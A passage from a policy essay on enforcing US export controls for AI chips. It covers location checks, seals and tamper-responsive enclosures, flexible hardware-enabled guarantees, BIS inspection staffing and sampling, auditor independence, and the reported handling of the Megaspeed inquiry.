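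The more basic problem is that finding a chip in Shenzhen does not bring it back. Under the Chip Security Act the chip would keep working, and American officials cannot collect it. The supplier would have to stop servicing it, but this penalty is less effective because other companies can do repairs. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that repaired banned Nvidia chips.

Location checks are more useful for stopping the next shipment. Suppose a shell company in Penang buys 1,000 chips a month and sends them all to China. If the seller checks locations once a year, it may deliver 12,000 chips before it notices. If it checks every week, and may not deliver more until the missing chips respond to the check, only the first 1,000 are smuggled, and perhaps a second batch already on its way. The smuggler then needs a new company and a new cover story, and investigators have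 a serial number, a buyer and a date for each missing chip. But the seller gives up 10,000 or more sales by checking every week, so it shouldn't decide how often to check.

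## Seals and enclosures for hardware in the supplier's own hands

Location checks, firmware reports and on-chip meters all depend on a secret key and a few circuits inside the compute provider's building. If an inspector visits twice a year, the provider has its servers to itself for the other 363 days, and an engineer could open one and work on it for a month without anyone outside knowing. Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can undermine attestation on current server hardware.

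The manufacturers didn't dispute the findings. Intel replied that such attacks lie outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier used to track a security flaw, and it told anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. When researchers extended the work to newer processors, Intel (2025) said its position had not changed. AMD (2025) likewise considered such attacks out of scope and planned no fixes. In December 2025, however, it released updates for a separate problem that also requires physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that problem outside the company's threat model. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 promises protection against basic physical attacks but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

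These limits are reasonable for the companies' intended customers. A bank that rents servers from Microsoft mostly trusts Microsoft's guards, and Intel notes that the owner of a machine can use certificates to prove that it controls the machine. That proof does little for a compute regulator, because the owner is the company the regulator wants to check, so the regulator has to add its own physical protection.

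### Seals and cameras

The cheapest protection is a numbered seal across the server's lid. An inspector fits it, writes down the number, and on the next visit checks that the seal is intact and the number still matches. A simple seal costs about a dollar, but the inspector's time costs far more. At five minutes a server, one person would need about ten weeks to check 5,000 servers, so inspectors would normally check a random sample.

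Let f be the share of servers that the provider has tampered with, s the chance that the inspector notices a tampered seal, and n the number of servers checked. Then:

chance of finding tampering = 1 − (1 − f × s)<sup>n</sup>

If the provider has opened 250 of its 5,000 servers and the inspector never misses a bad seal, checking 60 servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one opened server. If the inspector misses half the bad seals, the chance falls to 78%. If the provider has opened only five servers, the chance is about 6% even for a perfect inspector.

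The number of servers a provider would have to open depends on its goal. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data might take a single compromised device, while getting round a licensing rule might take thousands. An unreported training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need nearly 5,000 H100 servers for three months, so a provider that wanted to hide one by falsifying the meters would have to open a large share of those servers. Inspecting a sample of servers works well against that, but it would probably miss a provider that only wanted the secret key of one chip.

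Seals also fail because people can copy them or open and reclose them. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which defeated more than 200 kinds of seal, mostly with simple tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, identifies its traditional metal seals by random marks on the inside as well as by number. The agency photographs the marks before a seal is used and compares them when an inspector brings it back to Vienna. Inspectors can check newer types on the spot.

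Repairs are a bigger problem for data centres. The fault rate Meta reported from training Llama 3 is equivalent to about 6% of chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with 40,000 chips in 5,000 servers would have about 2,400 faults a year. Restarting the chip clears many faults, but even if only a third need a technician, the provider will have a legitimate reason to break about 800 seals a year, and could hide tampering among those repairs.

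Cameras help to distinguish repairs from tampering. Perhaps once a month, and whenever a seal is broken, the inspector compares the footage with the repair log to check that a technician was at the listed rack at the listed time and to see what was removed. Petrie and Aarne note that data centres typically have cameras already, which keeps the cost down, but the provider controls those cameras and stores the recordings. The IAEA uses cameras in sealed housings with backup batteries, and each camera digitally signs its pictures so that any later replacement can be detected. A regulator could do the same for a few thousand dollars a camera, plus the time to review the footage. Cameras don't help if somebody blocks the view or takes a server to a workbench out of sight, and they can't show what a technician is doing inside the machine.

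### Enclosures that show tampering or react to it

A seal protects only the joint it covers, while a tamper-evident enclosure surrounds the whole server, so anyone who wants to reach the chips has to damage it. In the simplest version, an inspector looks for damage on each visit. Petrie and Aarne also describe a wall with a conductive mesh inside it. The server produces a secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Cutting the wall changes those properties, so the server can no longer produce the key or sign valid reports. This lets the regulator check the enclosure every day over the network. The mesh needs no battery, but producing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

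Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years, and they want a version that operators could use within one to three years. They don't give a price, but they roughly guess that an acceptable burden would be 1 to 2% of a data centre's cost ordinarily and 5% if regulations require it. For a server with eight H100s, which costs about $300,000, that would be $3,000 to $6,000, or $15,000 if regulations require it.

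An inspector has to be able to see the evidence of tampering. Entrust's *Physical Security*, part of the manual for a small device that stores cryptographic keys, explains that the epoxy around the inner module would show signs of tampering, but nobody can inspect it because the outer case is sealed. A seal under an accelerator's cooling plate would have the same problem.

A tamper-responsive module erases its keys when it detects tampering, without needing an inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the regulator can investigate any that stop sending it. Commercial modules that protect keys in this way typically cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars.

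FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and level 3 requires the module to erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. At level 4, a protective envelope must completely surround the module and be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, even when the power is off. If it detects penetration, the module must immediately erase all unprotected keys. The module must also shut down or erase its keys if the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, and must resist attempts to make it malfunction.

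Few products meet level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They found no public report of anyone breaking these products, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. The cost per device is unknown, which matters a lot to a company that would need to open thousands.

Tamper-responsive devices can also trigger when no one has tampered with them. If one in 1,000 does so each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators will have 100 false alarms a year. If the devices only erase their keys, an inspector can examine the machines and issue new keys. If they permanently disable the accelerators, the owner loses around $3 million worth of chips a year, and the rules would need to settle who pays for them.

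### Why an accelerator is harder to enclose

A typical security module is about the size of an expansion card and uses a few tens of watts. One Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure.

A designer can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but the layer must then be very thin and conduct heat very well. The alternative is to enclose the cooling plate too and let air or liquid through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a simpler version in a product already on sale, with baffles behind the vents and a seal and tamper switches on the lid. But the product's certification,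 at level 3 of the previous version of the standard, covers only a small module inside the box.

The need for repairs limits how large an enclosure can be. At Meta's fault rate, an enclosure around one accelerator has a 6% chance of containing a fault within a year. The chance is 40% for a server with eight accelerators and 99% for a rack with 72. Every opening gives the provider access to the protected parts, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that stay sealed. They suggest including spare chips. Adding one spare to a server of eight lowers the chance of having fewer than eight working accelerators within a year from 40% to about 10%. But the spare adds 12.5% to the cost of the chips, well above the 5% they consider acceptable under a legal duty.

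Small enclosures have fewer faults and a smaller surface to defend, but designers have to fit them closely to each type of chip. A large, standard-sized box is quicker to develop and works with many types of accelerator. For a first system, a sealed server with supervised repairs seems more realistic than a sealed chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The enclosures described so far protect whatever the chip designer has built. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would put a separate computer inside the enclosure to check how the accelerator is being used. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out the main idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, working with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They had international agreements in mind, but the design also suits a regulator that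 doubts its own country's suppliers.

The extra computer, called the guarantee processor, would be small and have an open design. In the strongest version, it sits on the only route by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, a position called an *interlock*. It monitors all the traffic, can block it, and encrypts what leaves so that only approved accelerators can read it. This lets it check what went in and out without relying on the accelerator's reports or the designer's firmware. It also has a clock inside the tamper protection, because an operator who could turn back the time could keep using an expired permission.

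Counting the operations behind a model shows how this would work:

1. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of accelerators and the number of operations each has done.
2. When it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches its list.
3. The receiver adds any new accelerators to its own list and keeps the higher number for those already on it.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate with the list.

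A list of each accelerator's operations is better than a running total because data goes back and forth between accelerators, and a running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. The list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

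An operator might cheat by removing a half-trained model on a disk and bringing it back as new data with an operation count of zero. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data or make the operator wait before using it. They calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> in stages would take at least 30 months.

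The processor inside the enclosure could give the operator a signed certificate that a run complied with the rules, and the operator could pass it on without revealing the code or data. Cryptographic proofs alone could in theory do the same without new hardware, but IFP, an American think tank, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Updates can change the rules after the chips are installed, but several parties must sign each one. In the 2024 version, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working. They would also let owners return at any time to a permanent minimum rule, such as a cap on cluster size, to stop governments from steadily tightening the rules. Petrie and Aarne later acknowledged that nobody could fix a security flaw in that minimum version without the owners' cooperation.

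The response to tampering has also become less drastic. The 2024 design would destroy the accelerator by blowing large numbers of tiny fuses. By 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* made erasing the keys the basic response and destroying the accelerator optional.

| Part | What exists | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Level 4 modules for small security devices | Cooling, repair and resistance to states |
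| Guarantee processor | Open designs that could serve as a starting point | A version fast enough for the job that outsiders can check for hidden functions |
| Interlock | Network cards that encrypt traffic at high speed | Whether readings from the accelerator's memory can be trusted |
| Automatic checks | Software that records what a machine ran | Recognising prohibited work reliably across a large cluster |

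The 2024 team was also building a prototype from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit, with most of the cost in the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. A start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, though this is weak evidence of progress.

The scale of a large cluster makes the automatic checks difficult. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of the work of 100,000 accelerators would grow by a gigabyte every second. Counting operations avoids this problem because each device needs only a short summary. Checking a rule against a particular kind of training would require much more of the record, and they say this needs significant research.

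They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock, because data-centre companies can already replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own. But the card handles only traffic that leaves the server. In Nvidia's large racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate, faster links, so an interlock on the card alone would not cover much of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting those links as well might take about 3% of an H100's computing power. Nvidia is also a leading maker of network cards, so a regulator that relied on its cards would again be trusting the chip designer.

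If processors are fitted after manufacture, a supplier could also divert some accelerators before they receive one. The regulator would have to compare the number of enclosures with the number of chips that left the factory.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 and thought a $10 million to $100 million effort could produce a working version. If it proved easy to fit, deployment could follow in two to four years. If chip designers had to build it in, it would be delayed by several years, like any other new security hardware. No accelerator with the full system appears to be on sale in late 2026, so flexHEG can't help enforce the current US rules.

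### Would visible tampering be enough?

The IAEA has long used seals and cameras to show inspectors whether anyone has touched nuclear material since their last visit. These devices don't prevent tampering, and governments decide what to do about it. In December 2002 North Korea cut the agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The world knew within days, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

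A government has more power over a company than the IAEA has over a state. It can fine an American cloud provider, search its offices and stop its supply of chips. Petrie and Aarne treat such a company as a *covert* opponent, which breaks a rule only if it expects to get away with it and can involve only a few trusted employees. The risk of leaving evidence of tampering is usually enough to deter a company like that, but it would not deter a shell company in Penang that plans to disappear before the next inspection. Against the shell company, a chip that disables itself when tampered with would be much more useful than a seal that only shows the tampering afterwards.

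How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a supplier could benefit from tampering. The IAEA similarly bases its inspection intervals on how long each material takes to turn into a weapon. Its traditional goal is to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, spent fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within a year. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that takes 90 days on 38,000 H100s would take about five weeks on 100,000 H100s and roughly two weeks on 100,000 B200s. Inspectors who visited monthly would catch the slowest of these runs in time to stop it, but might not discover the fastest until it had finished. Faster chips therefore strengthen the case for enclosures that the regulator can check remotely every day.

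When a nuclear seal breaks by accident, inspectors can weigh and measure the material again to confirm that nothing is missing. Tampering is harder to rule out after an unexplained opening of a server, because an altered chip may look and behave exactly like the others. The regulator might have to stop accepting the server's reports until the provider replaces the server. If the provider has to pay for the replacement, it will have a good reason to look after the seals.

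## Inspectors, auditors and the independence of the regulator

A broken seal or a chip that stops responding only matters if somebody visits the data centre, works out what happened and can penalise the company responsible. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has few inspectors, covers many other kinds of export, and is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

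### From choosing a site to following up

BIS calls its inspections *end-use checks*. It makes some before a shipment, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, but most come afterwards, to confirm that the goods are where they should be. Suppose BIS wants to check 10,000 H100s that a provider in Johor, Malaysia, bought through three resellers. A good inspection would go like this:

1. Selection. BIS chooses the site because of a tip, an odd export record or a failed location check. It also visits some sites at random, so that a smuggler with tidy paperwork can't be sure of avoiding a visit.
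2. Preparation. The inspectors get the chips' serial numbers from Nvidia and the resellers. A list from the provider might leave out the very chips that have gone.
3. Notice. They tell the provider that they are coming, as late as the host country allows.
4. Counting. They pick chips from their own list and go to each one. The chip signs a random number with its secret key, since anyone can move a label from one machine to another.
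5. Questions. They compare contracts and usage logs with what they have seen, and talk to technicians without a manager in the room.
6. Follow-up. They record the result and the evidence for it, and set a deadline for explaining any gaps. If the provider misses the deadline, BIS can refuse licences, restrict the company or seek a fine.

A provider that has notice of an inspection can return missing equipment before the inspectors arrive. A hundred H100s fill about 13 servers and weigh less than two tonnes in total, so one lorry could bring them back overnight from a nearby warehouse. The provider could also use the time to move a Chinese customer's work to another site. Checking the chips' keys prevents the provider from passing off borrowed H100s as its own, but it doesn't prevent the provider from bringing back the ones it owns.

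BIS needs the host government's consent to inspect a foreign data centre. In China the commerce ministry arranges the visits, and it has sometimes delayed them for months. In October 2022 BIS set a limit of 60 days. If a government delays a check for longer, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that BIS had listed 31 parties in China in 2023 because it could not schedule timely checks. The threat of listing may reduce delay, but a company can still get weeks of warning before a check. The International Atomic Energy Agency can visit many nuclear sites at 24 hours' notice because governments agreed to this in advance. The United States could ask for similar terms before it approves large chip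 exports.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Report Highlights* summarised an audit of BIS's checks on goods that might reach Russia and Belarus. The auditors found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, documented results and completed enforcement actions against suspected violators. BIS accepted four of their six recommendations. The audit did not cover AI chips, but BIS uses the same kind of check for them, so the weaknesses probably extend beyond Russia and Belarus.

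### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect missing chips in Johor without seeing all 10,000. If 100 are missing, each chip they pick at random has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that 300 picks all turn up is about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%, so by checking 3% of the chips, inspectors will find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

This works only if the inspectors choose the 300 chips, because an operator would choose chips it still has, and the inspectors would find none missing.

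Inspectors also have to spread their sample across many servers. Someone stealing H100s would probably take whole servers, say 13 with eight chips each. If inspectors save time by checking every chip in 38 random servers, they check 304 chips but have only a 33% chance of finding any missing. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers raises that chance to 97%.

Small losses are much harder to find. If ten chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random will find a gap only about 26% of the time, and they would have to check about 2,600 to reach 95%.

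A chip may also be missing because it is being repaired. At Meta's fault rate, a site with 10,000 chips would send out about 200 a year for repair if a third of faults need a technician. If each is away for two weeks, about eight are absent on an ordinary day, and a sample of 300 has roughly a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors therefore need the repair records, and ideally a receipt from the repairer.

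### What BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was up from just over 1,400 the year before, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. The checks cover everything BIS controls, including guns and aircraft parts, and only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it checked the buyer on site before deciding in fewer than one case in 500.

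Export control officers at American embassies did 88% of the checks. There were only 12 of these officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), so each did an average of about 135 checks a year, or more than one every two working days. An officer with that workload can confirm that a company exists and look at some crates, but can hardly spend three days in a data centre.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, asked Congress for far more in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He said that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table gives his figures for 2026, his request for 2027, and the 2025 budget reported in The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

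| BIS enforcement unit | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (million) | $87 | $122 | $301 |
| Positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Staff overseas | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 figure for overseas staff counts only export control officers, and the later figures may include other officials. Agency heads usually say they need more money, but outsiders have found much the same problem. Newsday reported in December 2024 that a Senate committee blamed BIS's budget for limiting its checks abroad, and that the agency had too few Chinese speakers and experts on China.

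Congress may not give BIS the whole sum. The White House asked for $303 million for all of BIS in 2026. Legis1 reports that this year's request would add $215 million and bring the total to $450 million, which implies that BIS got only about $235 million last time. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would provide $414.2 million.

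A rough calculation suggests that the larger budget would be enough to inspect data centres properly. Suppose 500 sites abroad hold advanced American chips, and BIS wants to visit each of them twice a year. Checking 300 chips per visit at five minutes each would take 25 hours. With travel and paperwork, two inspectors would need about three days for each visit. The visits would take 6,000 working days a year, or about 30 full-time inspectors. BIS could draw that many from an overseas staff of 65, but not from a staff of 25 who also have other duties.

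BIS also has to retain its staff. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that Commerce assigned BIS agents to guard Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, usually three or four at a time. Commerce confirmed temporary assignments, citing credible threats against him, and said it had since increased the number of agents. Four agents equal a third of the dozen or so stationed abroad, though BIS has nearly 200 in total. According to RedState, former officials also told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months. Commerce did not respond to CBS about that claim.

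### Who appoints the auditor

Private auditors could take on some of this work. The same Senate committee recommended in 2024 that outside organisations periodically review the export control plans of advanced chip companies. The value of such a review depends largely on who hires the reviewer.

The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had to hire its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually over. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they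 could no longer pay an auditor for a false report.

A compute regulator could copy this almost exactly. Providers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign auditors from an approved list, and its own inspectors would repeat a few audits each year. An auditor who failed to notice that 500 chips were missing would lose the work. The main difficulty is finding auditors who understand data centres and don't also earn consulting fees from Google or Microsoft.

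Auditors also need evidence that doesn't come from the company they are auditing. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balances directly with the bank that supposedly held the money. Compute auditors could make the same mistake if they only read the provider's spreadsheet. They should compare it with records from the utility, the chip designer and the customers.

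Stephen Casper and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that auditors of AI developers who can only send questions to a model will miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings, training methods and documents. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest resembles today's limited outside testing, and the highest is meant to be reliable enough for an international treaty. Most compute rules wouldn't require auditors to examine a model, but levels of assurance would also be useful for audits of compute providers. A neocloud with 500 chips may need only a check of its paperwork, while one with 50,000 should expect on-site inspections.

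The auditor should send the report to the regulator and the company at the same time. If management sees it first, it can dispute each finding until the auditor softens the wording. An honest company still needs to see the report so that it can correct any mistakes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, signed a one-page agreement that includes outside audits. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of safeguards. Each company monitors what its models can do, has an internal team test its controls, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and assigns a committee of independent directors to see that problems are fixed.

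The accord is not legally enforceable, though it says that turning its steps into law later may make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no particular testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Each company can probably choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did.

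The accord also covers models rather than compute. Google has promised to check that its models don't help with weapons or break into other systems, and Nvidia has promised the same for any such models it develops. Neither has promised to let an auditor count chips, read customer contracts or examine firmware. A provider could therefore satisfy all four layers and still rent 20,000 chips to a restricted company.

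Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft and Amazon are among the five largest owners of AI compute, so a compute version of the accord with the same signatories would have large gaps.

### When the provider and the developer are one firm

Suppose a rule makes developers report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and wait three months for a review, and the delay would cost one developer $1 billion. An independent compute provider would lose little by reporting the run truthfully, and would risk a fine by lying to help the developer. A provider that owns a quarter of the developer would lose $250 million by reporting truthfully. If the provider and the developer are the same company, it would lose the full $1 billion, and there would be no customer invoices or bank payments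 to check its report against.

Misreporting is easier when the developer and the compute provider are the same firm, because a manager only has to tell a colleague which figure to send. A developer could bribe an independent provider, but the bribe would leave a trace and each company could threaten to expose the other.

Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, separation and competition law. For the longer term, they suggest rules like those for banks, which would make a provider's operating licence or its supply of advanced chips depend on compliance. They also mention the limits in some industries on companies that both run a platform and sell on it.

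A licence would let a regulator set conditions in advance. For instance, the regulator could require a provider to submit daily hashes of its usage log, admit inspectors who arrive without notice and accept the auditor assigned to it. Refusing entry would itself be a breach, so the regulator would no longer have to prove that the provider had lied about a particular training run.

Separation could be fairly mild. BT, which owns most of Britain's telephone lines, agreed in 2017 to put them in a legally separate company called Openreach, with its own board and a duty to treat BT's competitors equally. Google could similarly put its data centres in a subsidiary that sold compute to Google DeepMind under written contracts. Inspectors could then check the invoices, and the subsidiary's managers would have bonuses that did not depend on the next model. This would make collusion easier to see, but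 the same shareholders would own both companies and would still profit if the subsidiary lied.

Forcing Google to sell its data centres would go much further and could be costly, because Google designs its chips, buildings and models to work together, which may save a good deal of electricity and money. Separate companies can collude too, as the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI suggest. A sale seems hard to justify for the sake of honest reporting alone until inspections and separate accounts have failed.

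Licensing could also reduce competition. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a provider with sales of $10 billion, but 5% for one with sales of $100 million. Small neoclouds might sell out to the hyperscalers, leaving the regulator with fewer and more powerful companies to oversee. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their proposal would cover only providers able to support very large AI projects. That reasoning works for a rule about the largest training runs, but it is weaker for the November rule on remote access, whose limit is equivalent to only 757 H100s.

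A government could also misuse its power over licences, perhaps to punish a provider that rented chips to a political opponent. The law should therefore list the grounds for withdrawing a licence, require written reasons and let the provider appeal before it has to shut anything down. With the biggest companies, the regulator may be more likely to be too reluctant to withdraw a licence. Google knows that no regulator would close its data centres over a late report. A ban on adding new chips until the company complies would be a more believable threat, and customers could keep working in the meantime.

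### The handling of the Megaspeed inquiry

Even a proper inspection can achieve nothing if a superior drops the case. On 9 November 2026, The New York Times reported how the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore, had passed to the Justice Department a year earlier.

According to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which summarises the report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting, saying that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. The investigators refused, and Teter questioned their refusal. Some of them feared that the contact could compromise the inquiry, because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. They forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them within hours to follow the regulations. The Justice Department later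 asked Commerce to pause its work and then took over the case.

The companies and officials involved deny doing anything wrong. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. A Commerce official said Kessler had not told anyone to share information or meet Nvidia. Nvidia says it contacts officials to provide information and seek guidance. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*.

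The reported facts don't establish that Nvidia caused the transfer or gained from it. According to the opening of the Times report, reposted in Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, agents often talk to companies about cases that involve them. These agents were alarmed because Nvidia had invoked their superior's name. The transfer also has an ordinary explanation, since only the Justice Department can prosecute, and a company that feared prison sentences for its staff would be unlikely to want that department to take over.

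Still, the transfer may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed even if everyone acted properly. Commerce could have restricted the company without waiting for a criminal trial. International Business Times UK reports that other agencies proposed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List and that Commerce did not act. RedState names the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department and the US Trade Representative as supporters of the listing, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "Commerce has the pen". BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after its agents had inspected the company. It would help to know whether the Justice Department asked Commerce to delay the listing to protect the prosecution, because the delay is harder to explain if it did not.

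House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report* relays another New York Times allegation, that he tried to weaken the limits on chip sales to China. A company due to run a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese technology group is reportedly a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. None of this proves that he favoured anyone, and Commerce and Justice praised his department's work on Megaspeed in their joint statement. But a secretary should not make decisions that affect companies his family does business with.

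### Lobbying, policy changes and interference

Companies may lawfully try to change the rules. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental", though he had called it that to reporters a year earlier. Voters may dislike how much influence $5 million buys, but Congress dealt with the bill in public, American lobbyists must register and disclose what they spend, and Banks was able to return with a stricter bill.

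A government may also change its policy openly. When the administration decided to allow H200 sales to China, it announced the decision and BIS published the new policy, so critics could challenge it. The AI Diffusion Rule is a less clear case, because BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the rule but did not repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Agencies must submit rules to Congress, so on this view BIS may use its judgement in individual cases but can't stop enforcing a whole regulation without submitting that decision to Congress.

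Interference affects one company's case, and officials give no public reason for it. An official might delay an inspection, narrow a request for records or ask Nvidia which laboratory it would prefer. Each of these decisions could be innocent, which makes interference difficult to prove.

BIS could log every contact between a company and the investigators' superiors, and send the log to the inspector general at once. American law already has a similar rule for formal hearings, which requires officials to put private messages about the merits of a case on the public record. BIS would have to wait until the case closed to publish the log, to avoid warning suspects. Any order to pause or transfer an investigation should also be dated and signed, and give a reason.

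The November rule on remote access suggests another kind of protection, in which other departments step in. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. If Commerce was reluctant to offend Nvidia, the other departments acted as a proper check on it. But Commerce still has to enforce the rule, decide what "significant volume" means and grant the licences, and an unwilling agency could weaken the rule at each of these points without amending it.

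Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the government should put a central authority for AI risk in the Commerce Department, where it could consider industry's opportunities along with the dangers. The events of 2025 and 2026 make that look like a mistake. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, after years of criticism that it put promotion ahead of safety, and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate compute regulator would still be subject to politics, since presidents would appoint its leaders and Congress would fund it, but its head would not be responsible for selling more chips.

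Congress can also investigate. In November Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, as Lau and colleagues report. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS that cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's use of a statutory power to demand information on chip enforcement. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a 2025 law that requires Commerce to report to Congress each year, including on end-use checks. On 20 November, Commerce's inspector general also opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips.

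Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised more investigations. They will have the votes to issue subpoenas and a political reason to use them, so the inquiries may produce more documents than before but also more grandstanding. Congress is better at investigating past failures than at noticing promptly when an inspector has been taken off a case.

### Nvidia's new compliance bodies

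Huang told the Senate in written testimony that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The board has also set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee.

These people can see things that BIS can't easily see, such as a salesman's emails, a sudden discount, or an order that moves to a different reseller after Nvidia rejects the first one. They can stop a shipment the same afternoon, while BIS may need months to build a case. They can also change how Nvidia pays its sales staff, for example by taking back a bonus if the chips disappear.

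The committee makes it harder for the directors to say that nobody warned them. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no real effort to oversee a vital legal risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge let such a case proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes, partly because no board committee had been responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. If Nvidia's compliance officer warns the committee about a customer, the warning will be in the committee's records, and prosecutors could use it as evidence of what the company knew.

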